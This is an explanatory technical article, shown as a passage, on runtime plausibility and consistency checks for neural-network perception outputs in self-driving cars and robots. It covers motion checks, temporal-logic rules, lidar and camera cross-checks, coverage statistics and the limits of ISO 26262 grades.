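# Plausibility and consistency checks on neural network perception outputs

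## What the checks examine and what coverage means

Plausibility and consistency checks are tests that software runs on the output of a perception system while a vehicle, aircraft or robot operates. The perception system, today mostly a set of neural networks, turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which may cover objects (with their class, position, size, heading and speed), lanes, signals and the machine's own position. Planning software uses this description to steer and brake. A plausibility check tests whether an output is physically or logically possible. For example, an output that shows a car jumping five metres sideways within a tenth of a second fails the check. A consistency check tests whether two outputs, or an output and a measurement, can both be right. If a camera network reports an empty lane but the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses)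 detects a dense cluster of points in the same place, one of them is wrong. The software that runs these checks is called a monitor. An error is an output that differs from the truth by more than a stated tolerance, which many researchers call a "fault".

### From sensor data to the object list

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a self-driving car, the camera records her as a patch of pixels, the lidar as a small cluster of points, and the radar as an echo.

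A detection network takes the image and returns bounding boxes, which are rectangles around detected objects, each with a class and a score. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides these networks into one-stage detectors, which predict classes and box coordinates together, and slower but more accurate two-stage detectors, which first propose regions of interest and then classify them. The raw output often contains several overlapping boxes for one person, and a clean-up step keeps only the highest-scoring one. Another detector finds objects in the lidar points.

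A detection lasts for a single time step. Tracking links detections into a track, the history of one object. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a design in which each track has a score that rises when a matching detection arrives and falls when none does. A track is either tentative or confirmed. If a parked van briefly hides the pedestrian, the tracker continues her track using only predictions, which engineers call coasting.

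By now the camera and the lidar each have a track of the same woman. Fusion groups the tracks that seem to belong together, merges them into one entry, and matches the entry with the previous list so that she keeps her identity number. Geissler and colleagues designed their system for sensors along a road, but the same steps serve for the sensors on one car. The result is an entry in the object list, here with invented values:

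| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Track identifier | Number that stays with the object over time | 217 |
| Time stamp | Moment that the entry describes | 14.3 s |
| Class | Kind of object | Pedestrian |
| Position | Coordinates of the object | 30 m ahead, 2 m to the right |
| Velocity | Speed and direction of travel | 1.4 m/s to the left |
| Covariance | Expected statistical scatter of position and velocity | About 0.2 m and 0.3 m/s |
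| Dimensions | Length, width and height | 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.7 m |
| Heading | Direction in which the object faces | Left, across the road |
| Track status | Tentative or confirmed, updated or coasting | Confirmed, updated |
| Existence probability | Degree of trust that a real object is there | 0.97 |

The covariance describes how far a measurement is likely to scatter, assuming the object exists. It is not evidence that the object exists, because a false detection can also have a covariance that corresponds to a few centimetres of scatter. Geissler and colleagues therefore distinguish measurement uncertainty from plausibility, which they treat as trust in a hypothesis ("this object exists") after comparing it with prior knowledge or other sources.

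### Why the confidence score does not settle the matter

During development, engineers compare outputs with labels. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that there are no labels once the robot is at work. In most software, a monitor can read the system's state and check directly whether a required property holds. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that perception offers no such state to read. For example, the network's task is to determine whether a pedestrian stands at a given spot, and it would be unnecessary if the monitor already had that information.

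The network's own score looks like a way out. A classifier computes a raw number xᵢ for each class i, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into scores:

σ(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The formula divides a total of 1 among the classes that the network knows, giving each a positive score. The scores therefore look like probabilities, but the network still has to assign an object of any other kind to one of the known classes. The exponential also magnifies small differences between the raw numbers. With two classes, a difference of 3 gives the class with the higher number a score of 95 percent.

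In a toy experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with scores between 0.95 and 1. Dividing the raw outputs by 3 before applying the exponential, and rejecting everything with a top score below 0.6, filtered out a large part of the clothing without hurting performance on digits. But choosing the divisor and cutoff is much easier with the unfamiliar pictures at hand than for unfamiliar things a car may encounter in the future. Rahman and colleagues report that networks often make high-confidence errors on data unlike their training data, and researchers using assertions (logical rules on a network's output) have found such errors in working detectors too.

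### Kinds of error

The pedestrian's entry can go wrong in several ways. The system may miss her, or it may report a person where there is none, which is called a ghost object. It may classify her as a car. Or it may classify her correctly but get her position, size, heading or speed wrong.

The boundaries between these error classes depend partly on how errors are counted. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, note that a large position error can count as a missed object at the true position plus a ghost object at the reported one. The same output may therefore be counted as one error in one study and two in another.

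Buerkle and colleagues consider errors usually dangerous from about 1 metre in position, enough to move a pedestrian from the pavement onto the road, and from about 3 m/s in speed, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. They treat ghosts as a matter of comfort because ghosts cause needless braking or swerving. This seems to understate the risk, since needless hard braking in fast traffic endangers the drivers behind.

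Errors also differ in how long they last. A transient error lasts one or a few time steps, as when the pedestrian's position jumps two metres and jumps back. A persistent error stays the same over many steps. For example, Geissler and colleagues note that a collision or a gust from a passing lorry can knock a roadside sensor out of alignment, which shifts the measured position of every object in its view until somebody notices. Many checks react to change, so whether they catch an error often depends on how long it lasts.

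### What a monitor can compare an output with

With no truth to consult, a monitor needs knowledge that does not come from the output under test. There are four main sources.

Motion checks need the fewest resources. Objects have mass, so their speed and direction change within known limits, and an object's reported speed must match the distance it covers between two time steps. Other sensors measure the same scene using different physical principles, so lidar points should lie where the camera network places a car. Geometry provides another check, because a camera at a known height projects a person of a given size and distance to a predictable position and height in the image. Maps record features that rarely move, such as road edges, lanes and traffic lights, so they provide prior expectations about the scene.

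Cheng and colleagues' method instead monitors neuron activity inside the network and raises an alarm at patterns that never occurred in training. It tests whether the input resembles the training data but does not check the output.

The main weakness of these checks is that the sources they compare may not be independent. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give the example of two classifiers that learned from similar data and put the same wrong label on an object, so a check that compares them passes. Engineers call it a common-cause error when one cause makes several sensors, networks or checks wrong together.

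### Coverage, precision and false alarms

Coverage is the share of errors, in a stated class and setting, that at least one check flags. For a single check it equals what statisticians call recall. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check flags. Suppose that a check examines 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

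| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1 percent. Precision is 80 out of 179, about 45 percent, so more than half the alarms are false even though the check rarely flags a correct output. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong and coverage and the false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about 7 percent. Because precision depends on how common errors are, a figure from an experiment full of deliberate errors is a poor guide to precision on an ordinary drive.

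A monitor can have high precision but low coverage. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on a monitor for particle-physics detectors, tested a set of fixed threshold rules on 2,800 rows of detector data, 2,720 of them deliberately corrupted. The rules had 100 percent precision but caught only 33.2 percent of the corrupted rows. The perfect precision is less impressive than it sounds, because random alarms would have had 97 percent precision on the same data. Zero false alarms among 80 clean rows is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent.

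Small false alarm rates also add up. Buerkle and colleagues call the false alarm rate of their motion check negligible because it stays below 5 in 1,000. If the rate applies to each object at each update, then with 30 objects in view and ten updates a second, a rate of 5 in 1,000 would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a second.

Coverage depends heavily on which errors are counted. Buerkle and colleagues built a monitor from a motion check and a comparison with lidar, and altered the object list of a driving simulator by known amounts. The motion check caught more than 95 percent of transient position errors above 0.4 metres in one of their tests. It caught none of the constant position offsets, because an object that always appears two metres too far away still moves normally. It caught transient speed errors reliably above 2 m/s, but persistent ones only above 6 m/s. Buerkle and colleagues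 consider speed errors dangerous from 3 m/s, so the check can miss dangerous persistent errors of up to 6 m/s, which is faster than most pedestrians can run.

Coverage also depends on conditions. The lidar comparison levelled off near 90 percent at a simulated intersection, and again on real lidar recordings, because vehicles and people hid some objects from the sensor. It also worked reliably only for errors that moved an object away from the car. A reader therefore cannot tell whether "90 percent coverage" is a fair figure for this monitor or far too high without knowing the error class, the error size, the duration and the scene.

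An alarm also has to come in time, but a coverage table may count a late one as a success. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception system that processes ten images a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between images. If a check needs ten images before it can raise an alarm, the car loses 14 metres of braking distance.

### The ISO 26262 grades

Diagnostic coverage is the rate of detected failures divided by the rate of all failures, or h_D / (h_D + h_ND) in the notation of *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025). ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades this coverage as low, medium or high in an annex to its part on hardware, with typical levels of 60, 90 and 99 percent (ISO, 2018). For sensors, the annex rates a test of the valid range as low, a "rationality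 check" as medium and the correlation of several sensors as high.

The annex does not support applying these grades to perception networks, for example by assigning 90 percent coverage to a plausibility check on a network's output or 99 percent to a comparison of camera and lidar. The sensor failures it lists are out-of-range readings, offsets, stuck values and oscillations. Under the annex, each claimed figure should also have a rationale, such as fault injection or an analytical argument.

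A network can overlook a pedestrian without any failure of this sort, with the camera working and the processor multiplying correctly. Two processor cores that run the same program in lockstep have a high grade in the annex, because a defect in one core will show up as a difference between their outputs. But if both cores run the same network on the same image and the network is wrong, they produce the same wrong answer, so comparing them detects none of the network's errors.

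The arithmetic behind the grades runs into trouble as well. ISO computes the coverage of a part as a weighted average over its failure modes:

K = X·Kₓ + Y·K_y + Z·K_z, with X + Y + Z = 100 percent

In the formula, X, Y and Z are the shares of the failure modes, and each is multiplied by the coverage of that mode. A motion check that catches 95 percent of transient position errors and no persistent ones has about 86 percent coverage if 90 percent of the errors are transient, but only 19 percent if 20 percent are. An engineer can estimate the shares for a relay or a memory chip from experience with the part. A neural network has no stable shares to put into the formula, because its mix of errors changes with the street, the weather and every retraining.

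*Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, including those caused by the limits of perception algorithms. It is better suited to errors of this kind, although Antonante and colleagues found its guidance rather high-level.

### Where evidence about coverage comes from

Part of a check's coverage can be determined without experiments, by deriving from its equations which errors can never trigger it. The result holds for every network and every road on which the assumptions hold. Buerkle and colleagues used this approach to predict that persistent speed errors would be harder to find than transient ones, before they tested either. A derivation does not show how often the undetectable errors occur.

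Error injection, the deliberate alteration of outputs by known amounts, gives exact counts because the experimenter knows the correct values, but the experimenter also chooses the errors. Buerkle and colleagues started from the simulator's perfect object list, without a detection network, so their figures describe how the monitor responds to the errors they chose. Geissler and colleagues took their list of faults from real roadside installations and then simulated them, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

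Labelled recordings let researchers test checks on actual network errors, in the proportions found in that dataset. Such datasets contain few of the situations that matter most. Wörmann and colleagues note that one cannot expect to find recordings in which the car is about to hit someone. Unlabelled sensor data are plentiful, and researchers can use disagreements between sensors or networks to estimate how many errors a check misses. That estimate requires an assumption about how often the sources fail together, which nobody can observe without labels.

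Crash investigations and recalls document errors that went uncaught in real traffic and caused harm. One example is the inquiry into the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. These sources can prove that a gap exists, but they can't be used to calculate coverage because nobody counts the errors that a monitor caught or that had no consequences.

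## Checks on how objects move over time

Motion checks compare the current object list with earlier ones. They need no second sensor, but they depend on how well the tracker links detections of the same object.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical arrangement in which the YOLO detector draws boxes around the objects in each camera image. A tracker from the SORT family predicts where each known object should appear in the new image, using a Kalman filter (an algorithm that blends a prediction with a noisy measurement). The tracker scores how well each new box fits each prediction, gives the best-matching box the object's existing identifier and corrects the track with the new measurement. A box that fits no prediction starts a new track.

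### Simple rules on tracks

Once objects have identifiers, engineers can write simple rules. An object should not repeatedly disappear from the list and reappear, change class, or jump from one position to another.

PerceMon checks such rules while a system runs. Under its flicker rule, any object that lies well inside the image and has a confidence above 0.8 must also have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The rule ignores objects near the image border because they may be entering or leaving the view. It will still flag a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image if the detector immediately gives her a confidence above 0.8.

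In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) allow for objects that pass behind others. If a confidently detected object disappears somewhere other than the image border, its box must overlap the box of another object that could be hiding it. They used this rule to test the human labels in KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 sequences, so a sound rule can fail because the reference data are wrong.

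Another of their rules requires a car driving towards the vehicle to have been in the previous frame. In a recording from the nuScenes dataset, a car ahead has no lidar points and no label in one frame, then has both in the next. The rule flags the gap only once the car has appeared. Rules on tracks don't apply to an object that the detector never finds, because it has no track.

To catch jumps, PerceMon requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30 percent of its area. If the box keeps its size and moves sideways, it can shift by up to 70 percent of its width. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide, that is 0.42 metres per image, or about 4 m/s at ten images a second. For a 4.5-metre car crossing the view, it is about 31 m/s. The rule is therefore strict for pedestrians and very loose for cars. Camera rotation can also cause failures. When a vehicle turns at 30 degrees per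 second, everything in the image shifts by 3 degrees between images, or 1.6 metres at a distance of 30 metres, so the box of a pedestrian standing still would fail the test.

### Predicting the next position

Buerkle and colleagues avoid this problem by working with positions on the ground, in metres. Their motion check takes two successive entries for the same object, dt seconds apart. Each entry contains a position (x, y), a speed v and a heading θ. The check first estimates the acceleration a and the turn rate ω:

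a = (v₂ − v₁) / dt

ω = (θ₂ − θ₁) / dt

It then predicts where the object should be at the second time step, assuming that a and ω stayed constant in between:

x̂₂ = x₁ + v₁·dt·cos θ₁ + ½·dt²·(a·cos θ₁ − v₁·ω·sin θ₁)

ŷ₂ = y₁ + v₁·dt·sin θ₁ + ½·dt²·(a·sin θ₁ + v₁·ω·cos θ₁)

The term with v₁·dt is the distance the object would cover at its old speed and heading. The term with dt² corrects for braking, speeding up and turning.

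Every measurement has a margin of error, and the check calculates how far these margins could distort its estimates. It raises an alarm if any of these conditions holds:

- The acceleration or braking exceeds 7 m/s² by more than its margin of error.
- The turn rate exceeds 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds (450 degrees per second) by more than its margin of error.
- The distance between the predicted and the measured position exceeds their combined margins.

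The turn-rate limit is generous, perhaps because pedestrians can turn on the spot. With updates every 0.1 seconds and a heading uncertainty of 10 degrees, an object's heading can change by 59 degrees between two entries before this limit triggers an alarm.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the object list shows it 1 metre further on at 10.4 m/s. The estimated acceleration is 4 m/s² and the predicted distance is 1.02 metres, so the new entry passes. If the new entry wrongly gives 13 m/s, the estimated acceleration is 30 m/s². An uncertainty of 1 m/s in each speed gives that estimate a margin of about 14 m/s², and the remaining 16 m/s² is well above the limit, so the check raises an alarm. The position test would miss this error, because the predicted distance of 1.15 metres is only 15 centimetres off.

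When the speed returns to 10 m/s in the next entry, the car appears to brake at 30 m/s², so the check raises another alarm even though that entry is correct. An alarm shows that two entries are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

### Which errors the motion check can detect

The same reasoning gives the smallest transient speed error that the acceleration limit can detect. Let an object move at constant speed v, and let the second entry report v + dv. The estimated acceleration is then dv/dt. Both speeds have an uncertainty of Δv, and independent uncertainties add as squares, so the margin on the acceleration is √(Δv² + Δv²)/dt, or √2·Δv/dt. The check raises an alarm if

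dv/dt − √2·Δv/dt > a_max

Multiplying by dt gives the threshold:

dv > a_max·dt + √2·Δv

With a_max = 7 m/s², dt = 0.1 s and Δv = 1 m/s, the threshold is 0.7 + 1.4, or about 2.1 m/s. This agrees with the measured limit of about 2 m/s.

Two thirds of the threshold comes from uncertainty in the speed measurement. Halving the update interval lowers the threshold only to about 1.8 m/s, while reducing the speed uncertainty to 0.3 m/s lowers it to 1.1 m/s. The threshold also rises to 2.6 m/s if a car brakes at 5 m/s² while its reported speed is too high, because the braking cancels part of the apparent acceleration.

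The acceleration limit cannot detect a constant speed offset. If both entries give the speed as v + dv, the difference between them is zero, and so is the estimated acceleration. Only the position prediction can reveal the error, because the predicted displacement is (v + dv)·dt while the object moves v·dt. With an offset of 3 m/s and an interval of 0.1 seconds, the gap of dv·dt is 30 centimetres.

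This gap has to exceed the position margins. Buerkle and colleagues assume an uncertainty of 0.1 metres in each coordinate, which makes the combined margin at least 0.28 metres. The smallest detectable offset is therefore at least 2.8 m/s with updates every 0.1 seconds, and at least 5.7 m/s with updates every 0.05 seconds. Uncertainty in speed and heading raises both figures. This uncertainty matters most for fast objects. After a car has travelled two metres, a heading error of 10 degrees produces a sideways error of 35 centimetres.

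Frequent updates make transient speed errors easier to detect but constant ones harder. A monitor could run the check twice, once against the previous entry and once against an entry from half a second earlier, but the assumption of constant acceleration and turn rate is less reliable over the longer interval.

No part of the check detects a constant position offset. If each reported position is wrong by c, the prediction starts from x₁ + c and the next measurement is x₂ + c, so c cancels when the check subtracts one from the other. Speed and heading are still correct, so the other limits don't detect the offset either. This is true for an offset of any size, whether 50 centimetres or 50 metres. The check can detect the offset only when it begins or ends, because the object then seems to jump. An offset that is present from the first detection, or that grows slowly, causes no such jump.

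### The cost of tight limits

A limit of 7 m/s² is lower than what cars can do, since a car with good tyres can brake at 9 or 10 m/s² on a dry road. Braking that hard causes no alarm with the settings above, because the estimated braking would have to exceed 7 + 14, or 21 m/s². But if a more accurate sensor reduces the speed uncertainty to 0.1 m/s, the alarm level drops to 8.4 m/s², and the check flags a car that really is braking in an emergency.

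Engineers can fix this with little loss of sensitivity by raising the limit. At an interval of 0.1 seconds, a limit of 12 m/s² raises the smallest detectable speed error by only 0.5 m/s. But a limit high enough to allow for a crash would be too high to be useful. A car that hits a wall at 15 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds decelerates at 150 m/s², and with a limit that high, the check would miss speed errors of up to 15 m/s.

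How much a false alarm matters depends on how the vehicle responds to it. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that the planning software could make worst-case assumptions about a doubtful value. If a car in front brakes hard and the check doubts its new speed, the worst case is that the car really is braking, so the vehicle reacts correctly. If the software instead rejects the new speed and keeps the old one, it will treat the car as still moving at the moment it stops.

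Cargo that falls off a lorry can break several rules. A box appears mid-scene with no history, and the tracker may briefly give it the lorry's identifier. The detector may have no suitable class for it and switch between several. Its reported heading swings around as it tumbles, and it loses speed abruptly when it hits the road. All of these reports may be correct. Buerkle and colleagues measured the motion check's low false alarm rate on simulated pedestrians with random noise added to their positions, so that rate does not indicate how the check would perform on such events.

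Tracker mistakes also look like impossible motion. When two pedestrians pass each other, the tracker may swap their identifiers, so each track jumps from one person to the other even though both reported positions are correct. Flagging this jump is a false alarm if the vehicle's software needs only positions, but not if it predicts each person's path from their past movement, because the swap gives it the wrong history.

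### How smoothing hides errors

A tracker usually smooths its output, which can remove the evidence that a motion check needs. In simplified form, a Kalman filter computes each new position as

new position = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction)

where K is a weight between 0 and 1. A small K makes the filter trust its prediction and follow new measurements slowly.

Suppose K is 0.1 and the detector's measurements suddenly shift by 2 metres and stay there. The tracker's output moves by 20 centimetres in the first step, 18 in the second and 16 in the third. Each step is below the 28-centimetre position margin, so the motion check passes them all. After seven steps, the reported position is more than a metre off, which Buerkle and colleagues consider dangerous. A check on the raw measurements would have flagged the 2-metre jump at once.

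A real filter usually adjusts its speed estimate as well, which brings the reported speed and position into agreement. The motion check then compares the filter's output with a motion model much like the one that produced it, so the two tend to agree even when both are wrong.

Smoothing also reduces the effect of brief errors. If the measurement is off by 2 metres for a single time step, the output is off by only 20 centimetres, which is harmless. The filter mainly hides errors that last.

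Coasting has a similar effect on flicker rules, because a pedestrian the detector misses for three frames still has an unbroken track in the object list. Many trackers also discard measurements that lie too far from the prediction. If a car stops abruptly, such a tracker may reject the correct measurements and continue the track at the old speed. The track remains smooth and passes the motion check while it moves further ahead of the real car.

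A monitor can avoid much of this by checking the difference between measurement and prediction before the filter blends them. But raw detections have no identifiers, so the monitor must either rely on the tracker's links or make its own. The error-injection results for the motion check don't measure the effect of smoothing, because no tracker smoothed the injected errors.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

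A rule such as "an object must not change class" is ambiguous, for example about whether it still applies if the object disappears for a frame. Writing the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, removes such ambiguity and lets software check the rule automatically.

Older temporal logics work with a fixed set of signals, such as speed and temperature, and cannot easily handle a list of objects whose length changes from frame to frame. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) to handle such lists. A TQTL rule can refer to every object in a frame, store the time when it selected an object, and compare the object's class or confidence with later values. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which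 also lets rules use the overlap, area and distance of boxes. PerceMon uses a closely related language.

In words, one STPL rule is that once an object has a class, it keeps that class for as long as it appears. In symbols:

□ ∀Id₁@x. ( C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀Id₂. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₂) = C(Id₁) ) )

The box □ means "in this frame and every later one". The expression ∀Id₁@x goes through all objects in the frame and stores the frame number as x. C is an object's class, with 0 meaning none yet. F is the number of the frame being checked, so F − x ≥ 1 selects later frames. The formula therefore requires every later entry with the same identifier to have the same class. The complete rule also gives the system one second to assign a class to a new object.

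Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the rule on six KITTI frames and the output of a detector named SqueezeDet. They assigned the identifiers by hand. The object with identifier 2 broke the rule:

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Left and right edge of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
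| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The change in frame 2 is a real detector error, or at least a real inconsistency, because the new box shares 87 percent of its area with the one before. The change in frame 4 is less clearly real, because the new box is half as wide and closely matches another box from frame 3, which SqueezeDet had classified as a pedestrian under a different identifier. The detector may have drawn one box around the rider and bicycle and another around the rider alone, and the identifier may have moved from the first to the second.

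A rule can also apply to confidence. In an example from Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, if a cyclist is detected with confidence above 70 percent, that confidence must not fall below 60 percent in the next five frames. The cyclist in the table breaks this rule immediately, with a drop from 75 to 57 percent.

Inconsistent identifiers can also hide violations. One STPL rule requires an object that leaves on the right side of the image to come back from the right. The six frames satisfy this rule, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that its precondition was never met because the identifiers were inconsistent. The frames also satisfy a rule about pedestrians with a confidence above 0.8, because they contain no such pedestrians. A monitor should therefore record how often each rule applied, because a rule that never applies counts as satisfied.

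There is little evidence from real detectors. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019), in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, compared YOLO and SqueezeDet using TQTL and concluded that the rules give useful information even without labels. The PerceMon experiments used YOLO and a tracker in simulated scenes, including a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. These experiments measured only computing time, so they do not show how many errors the rules caught or how many alarms were false.

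PerceMon took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten, a small fraction of the 100 milliseconds between images at ten frames a second. Computation time rises steeply for complicated rules, because the monitor may have to try every combination of objects. A rule that refers to three objects has 125 combinations in a scene with five objects and 27,000 in a scene with thirty.

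### Monitoring without an object list

Some newer robots have no object list. One network converts the camera image into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and another computes an action from it. This leaves no positions or identifiers for a rule to use.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines rules on the embeddings themselves. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings, so an engineer can define a condition with reference images. For example, images of an empty gripper can define the condition "the gripper is not holding the object". The condition holds as long as the current embedding is close enough to one of the reference embeddings. Temporal logic combines such conditions into rules, such as requiring that a condition always hold or that one condition hold first and another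 later.

In one example, the largest permitted distance is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule "the gripper never holds the object" fails in the fourth frame, where the gripper has in fact grasped it.

The result depends on the permitted distance. Kapoor and colleagues either choose the value that best matches labelled examples or use conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the share of missed events. For the latter, they record the largest distance at which the condition still held in each calibration run and sort these distances. With 99 runs and a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, they would choose the 90th smallest. In a simulated navigation task, using the conformal value raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

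On recordings of real robot arms, the method achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so we can't infer much about how newer models would do. The method also put the phases of the task in the wrong order in one of the five recordings, where different phases had similar embeddings.

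*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) still uses physical quantities such as distance and speed, but estimates them directly from images. Its network predicts the margin by which the system satisfies a condition, and conformal prediction turns this estimate into a cautious lower bound. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and the network estimates that the smallest distance over the last few seconds was 3.5 metres, a margin of 1.5 metres. If calibration shows that the network rarely overestimates the margin by more than 0.6 metres, the monitor reports a margin of at least 0.9 metres.

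Engineers can combine the conditions into new rules without retraining or recalibrating the network. Hoxha and colleagues compare two versions. The first predicts only current values and stores them, and the second directly predicts results over a whole time window. The first gives tighter bounds over short windows, while the second gives bounds up to four times tighter over long ones. Both achieved the promised reliability on recordings from Waymo's vehicles.

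The statistical guarantees in both papers assume that new situations resemble the calibration data, so they may fail in a snowstorm if all the calibration runs took place in sunshine. These monitors are also less independent than a motion check, because they use a trained network to interpret the camera images, while a motion check relies on physical limits on acceleration. If glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, the monitor's network and the network that steers the vehicle may both miss her.

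## Checks between sensors and between software modules

A second sensor can expose the constant position offsets that a motion check misses, because it measures an object's current position. To compare the two outputs, a monitor first has to convert them to the same coordinates and the same moment, then work out which entries describe the same object. An error in any of these steps can make two correct outputs look inconsistent.

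### Preparing two outputs for comparison

Each sensor measures positions relative to itself. Software converts them into a frame of reference fixed to the vehicle:

p_vehicle = R·p_sensor + t

Here t is the sensor's position on the vehicle, and R is a rotation that corrects for the direction it points. Engineers determine both by calibration. If the stored direction of a camera is wrong by half a degree, the calculated position of an object 60 metres away shifts sideways by about half a metre, even if the network located the object perfectly in the image.

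Sensors also measure at different moments. A car approaching at a relative speed of 30 m/s gets 90 centimetres closer in 30 milliseconds. In a simulation study of the Apollo driving software, Antonante and colleagues pair the outputs that are closest in time. When a test compares detections from successive time steps, they first move each object by its speed multiplied by the time gap. If a sensor gives no speed, they use the average speed for the object's class and allow a larger difference.

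The monitor then matches the entries of the two lists, choosing the pairs with the smallest total distance between partners. In the Apollo study, three tests follow:

- Both lists must contain the same number of objects.
- Matched objects must be less than 2.5 metres apart.
- Matched objects must have the same class.

The 2.5-metre tolerance allows for most differences in calibration and timing, but Buerkle and colleagues consider position errors of 1 metre or more dangerous.

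The tests can detect an error but misclassify it. If the camera network misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost object 20 metres away, the number of objects is still correct, so the counting test passes. The matching step then pairs the real pedestrian in the lidar list with the ghost in the camera list, and the monitor reports a position error instead of a missed detection and a false one.

Occlusion causes false alarms. The Apollo tests cover only the area within both sensors' fields of view, but an object in this area can still be hidden from one of them. For example, a lidar on the roof can detect a cyclist behind a low parked car that hides the cyclist from a radar in the bumper. The counting test then fails even though both detectors worked correctly.

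A fixed tolerance also suits some objects better than others, because a camera estimates short distances much more accurately than long ones. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest dividing the difference between the camera's distance d_c and the radar's distance d_r by the uncertainties σ of both:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

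The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the camera and radar distances differ by 4 metres, e is about 1.1 for a remote car with uncertainties of 3 metres for the camera and 0.5 metres for the radar. For a nearby car with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres for each sensor, e is about 4, which is much stronger evidence of an error. The result is reliable only if the stated uncertainties are accurate, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a disturbed sensor's output can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high.

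### Comparing the object list with lidar points

These tests need a second detector, which makes errors of its own. Buerkle and colleagues do without one by comparing the object list directly with the lidar points. They use an occupancy grid, an overhead map that divides the surroundings into square cells.

The check first discards points on the ground and on structures that the vehicle can pass under. Each remaining point raises the occupancy probability P of its cell. The check then draws a region around each entry in the object list, consisting of the object's reported outline, its stated uncertainty and a safety margin of 0.1 metres. Let c be 1 for a cell inside the region of object o and 0 for a cell outside it. The check calculates two quantities:

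η(o) = maximum of c·P over all cells

κ(cell) = minimum of (1 − c)·P over all objects

η is the highest occupancy probability inside the object's region. If it is below 0.8, the lidar offers too little evidence of a solid object there, and the check reports a suspected ghost. κ equals P for a cell that lies outside every region, and 0 for a cell that lies inside at least one. If κ exceeds 0.8, something solid stands where the object list has nothing, and the check reports a suspected miss.

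For example, the lidar points from a pedestrian 30 metres ahead might give one cell a probability of 0.93. If the region of her entry covers this cell, η is 0.93 and κ is 0, so both rules are satisfied. If the network misses her, κ is 0.93 and the check reports a miss. If the network places her on an empty patch five metres away, the check reports a ghost there and a miss at her true position.

Walls and hedges also fill cells, so the miss rule must either apply only to the road area or use an object list that includes such structures. The ghost rule as written would flag a correct entry if a van blocked the lidar's view of the pedestrian, because her region would contain no occupied cells. A monitor can ignore regions that no laser pulse could reach, but then it can't detect errors on hidden objects.

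The formulas also let some errors pass. A single occupied cell satisfies the ghost rule, so a ghost pedestrian passes if its region contains a lamp post. The formulas do not include object class, and an entry that is too large still covers the occupied cells, so a bicycle reported as a lorry passes both rules. The region also grows with the uncertainty that the perception system reports, so the output being tested partly determines how strict the test is.

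The formulas also omit speed. If a moving car's box wrongly covers a stationary pedestrian, neither rule raises an alarm, and the planning software will then predict that the spot will be free a second later.

### How far an object can shift unnoticed

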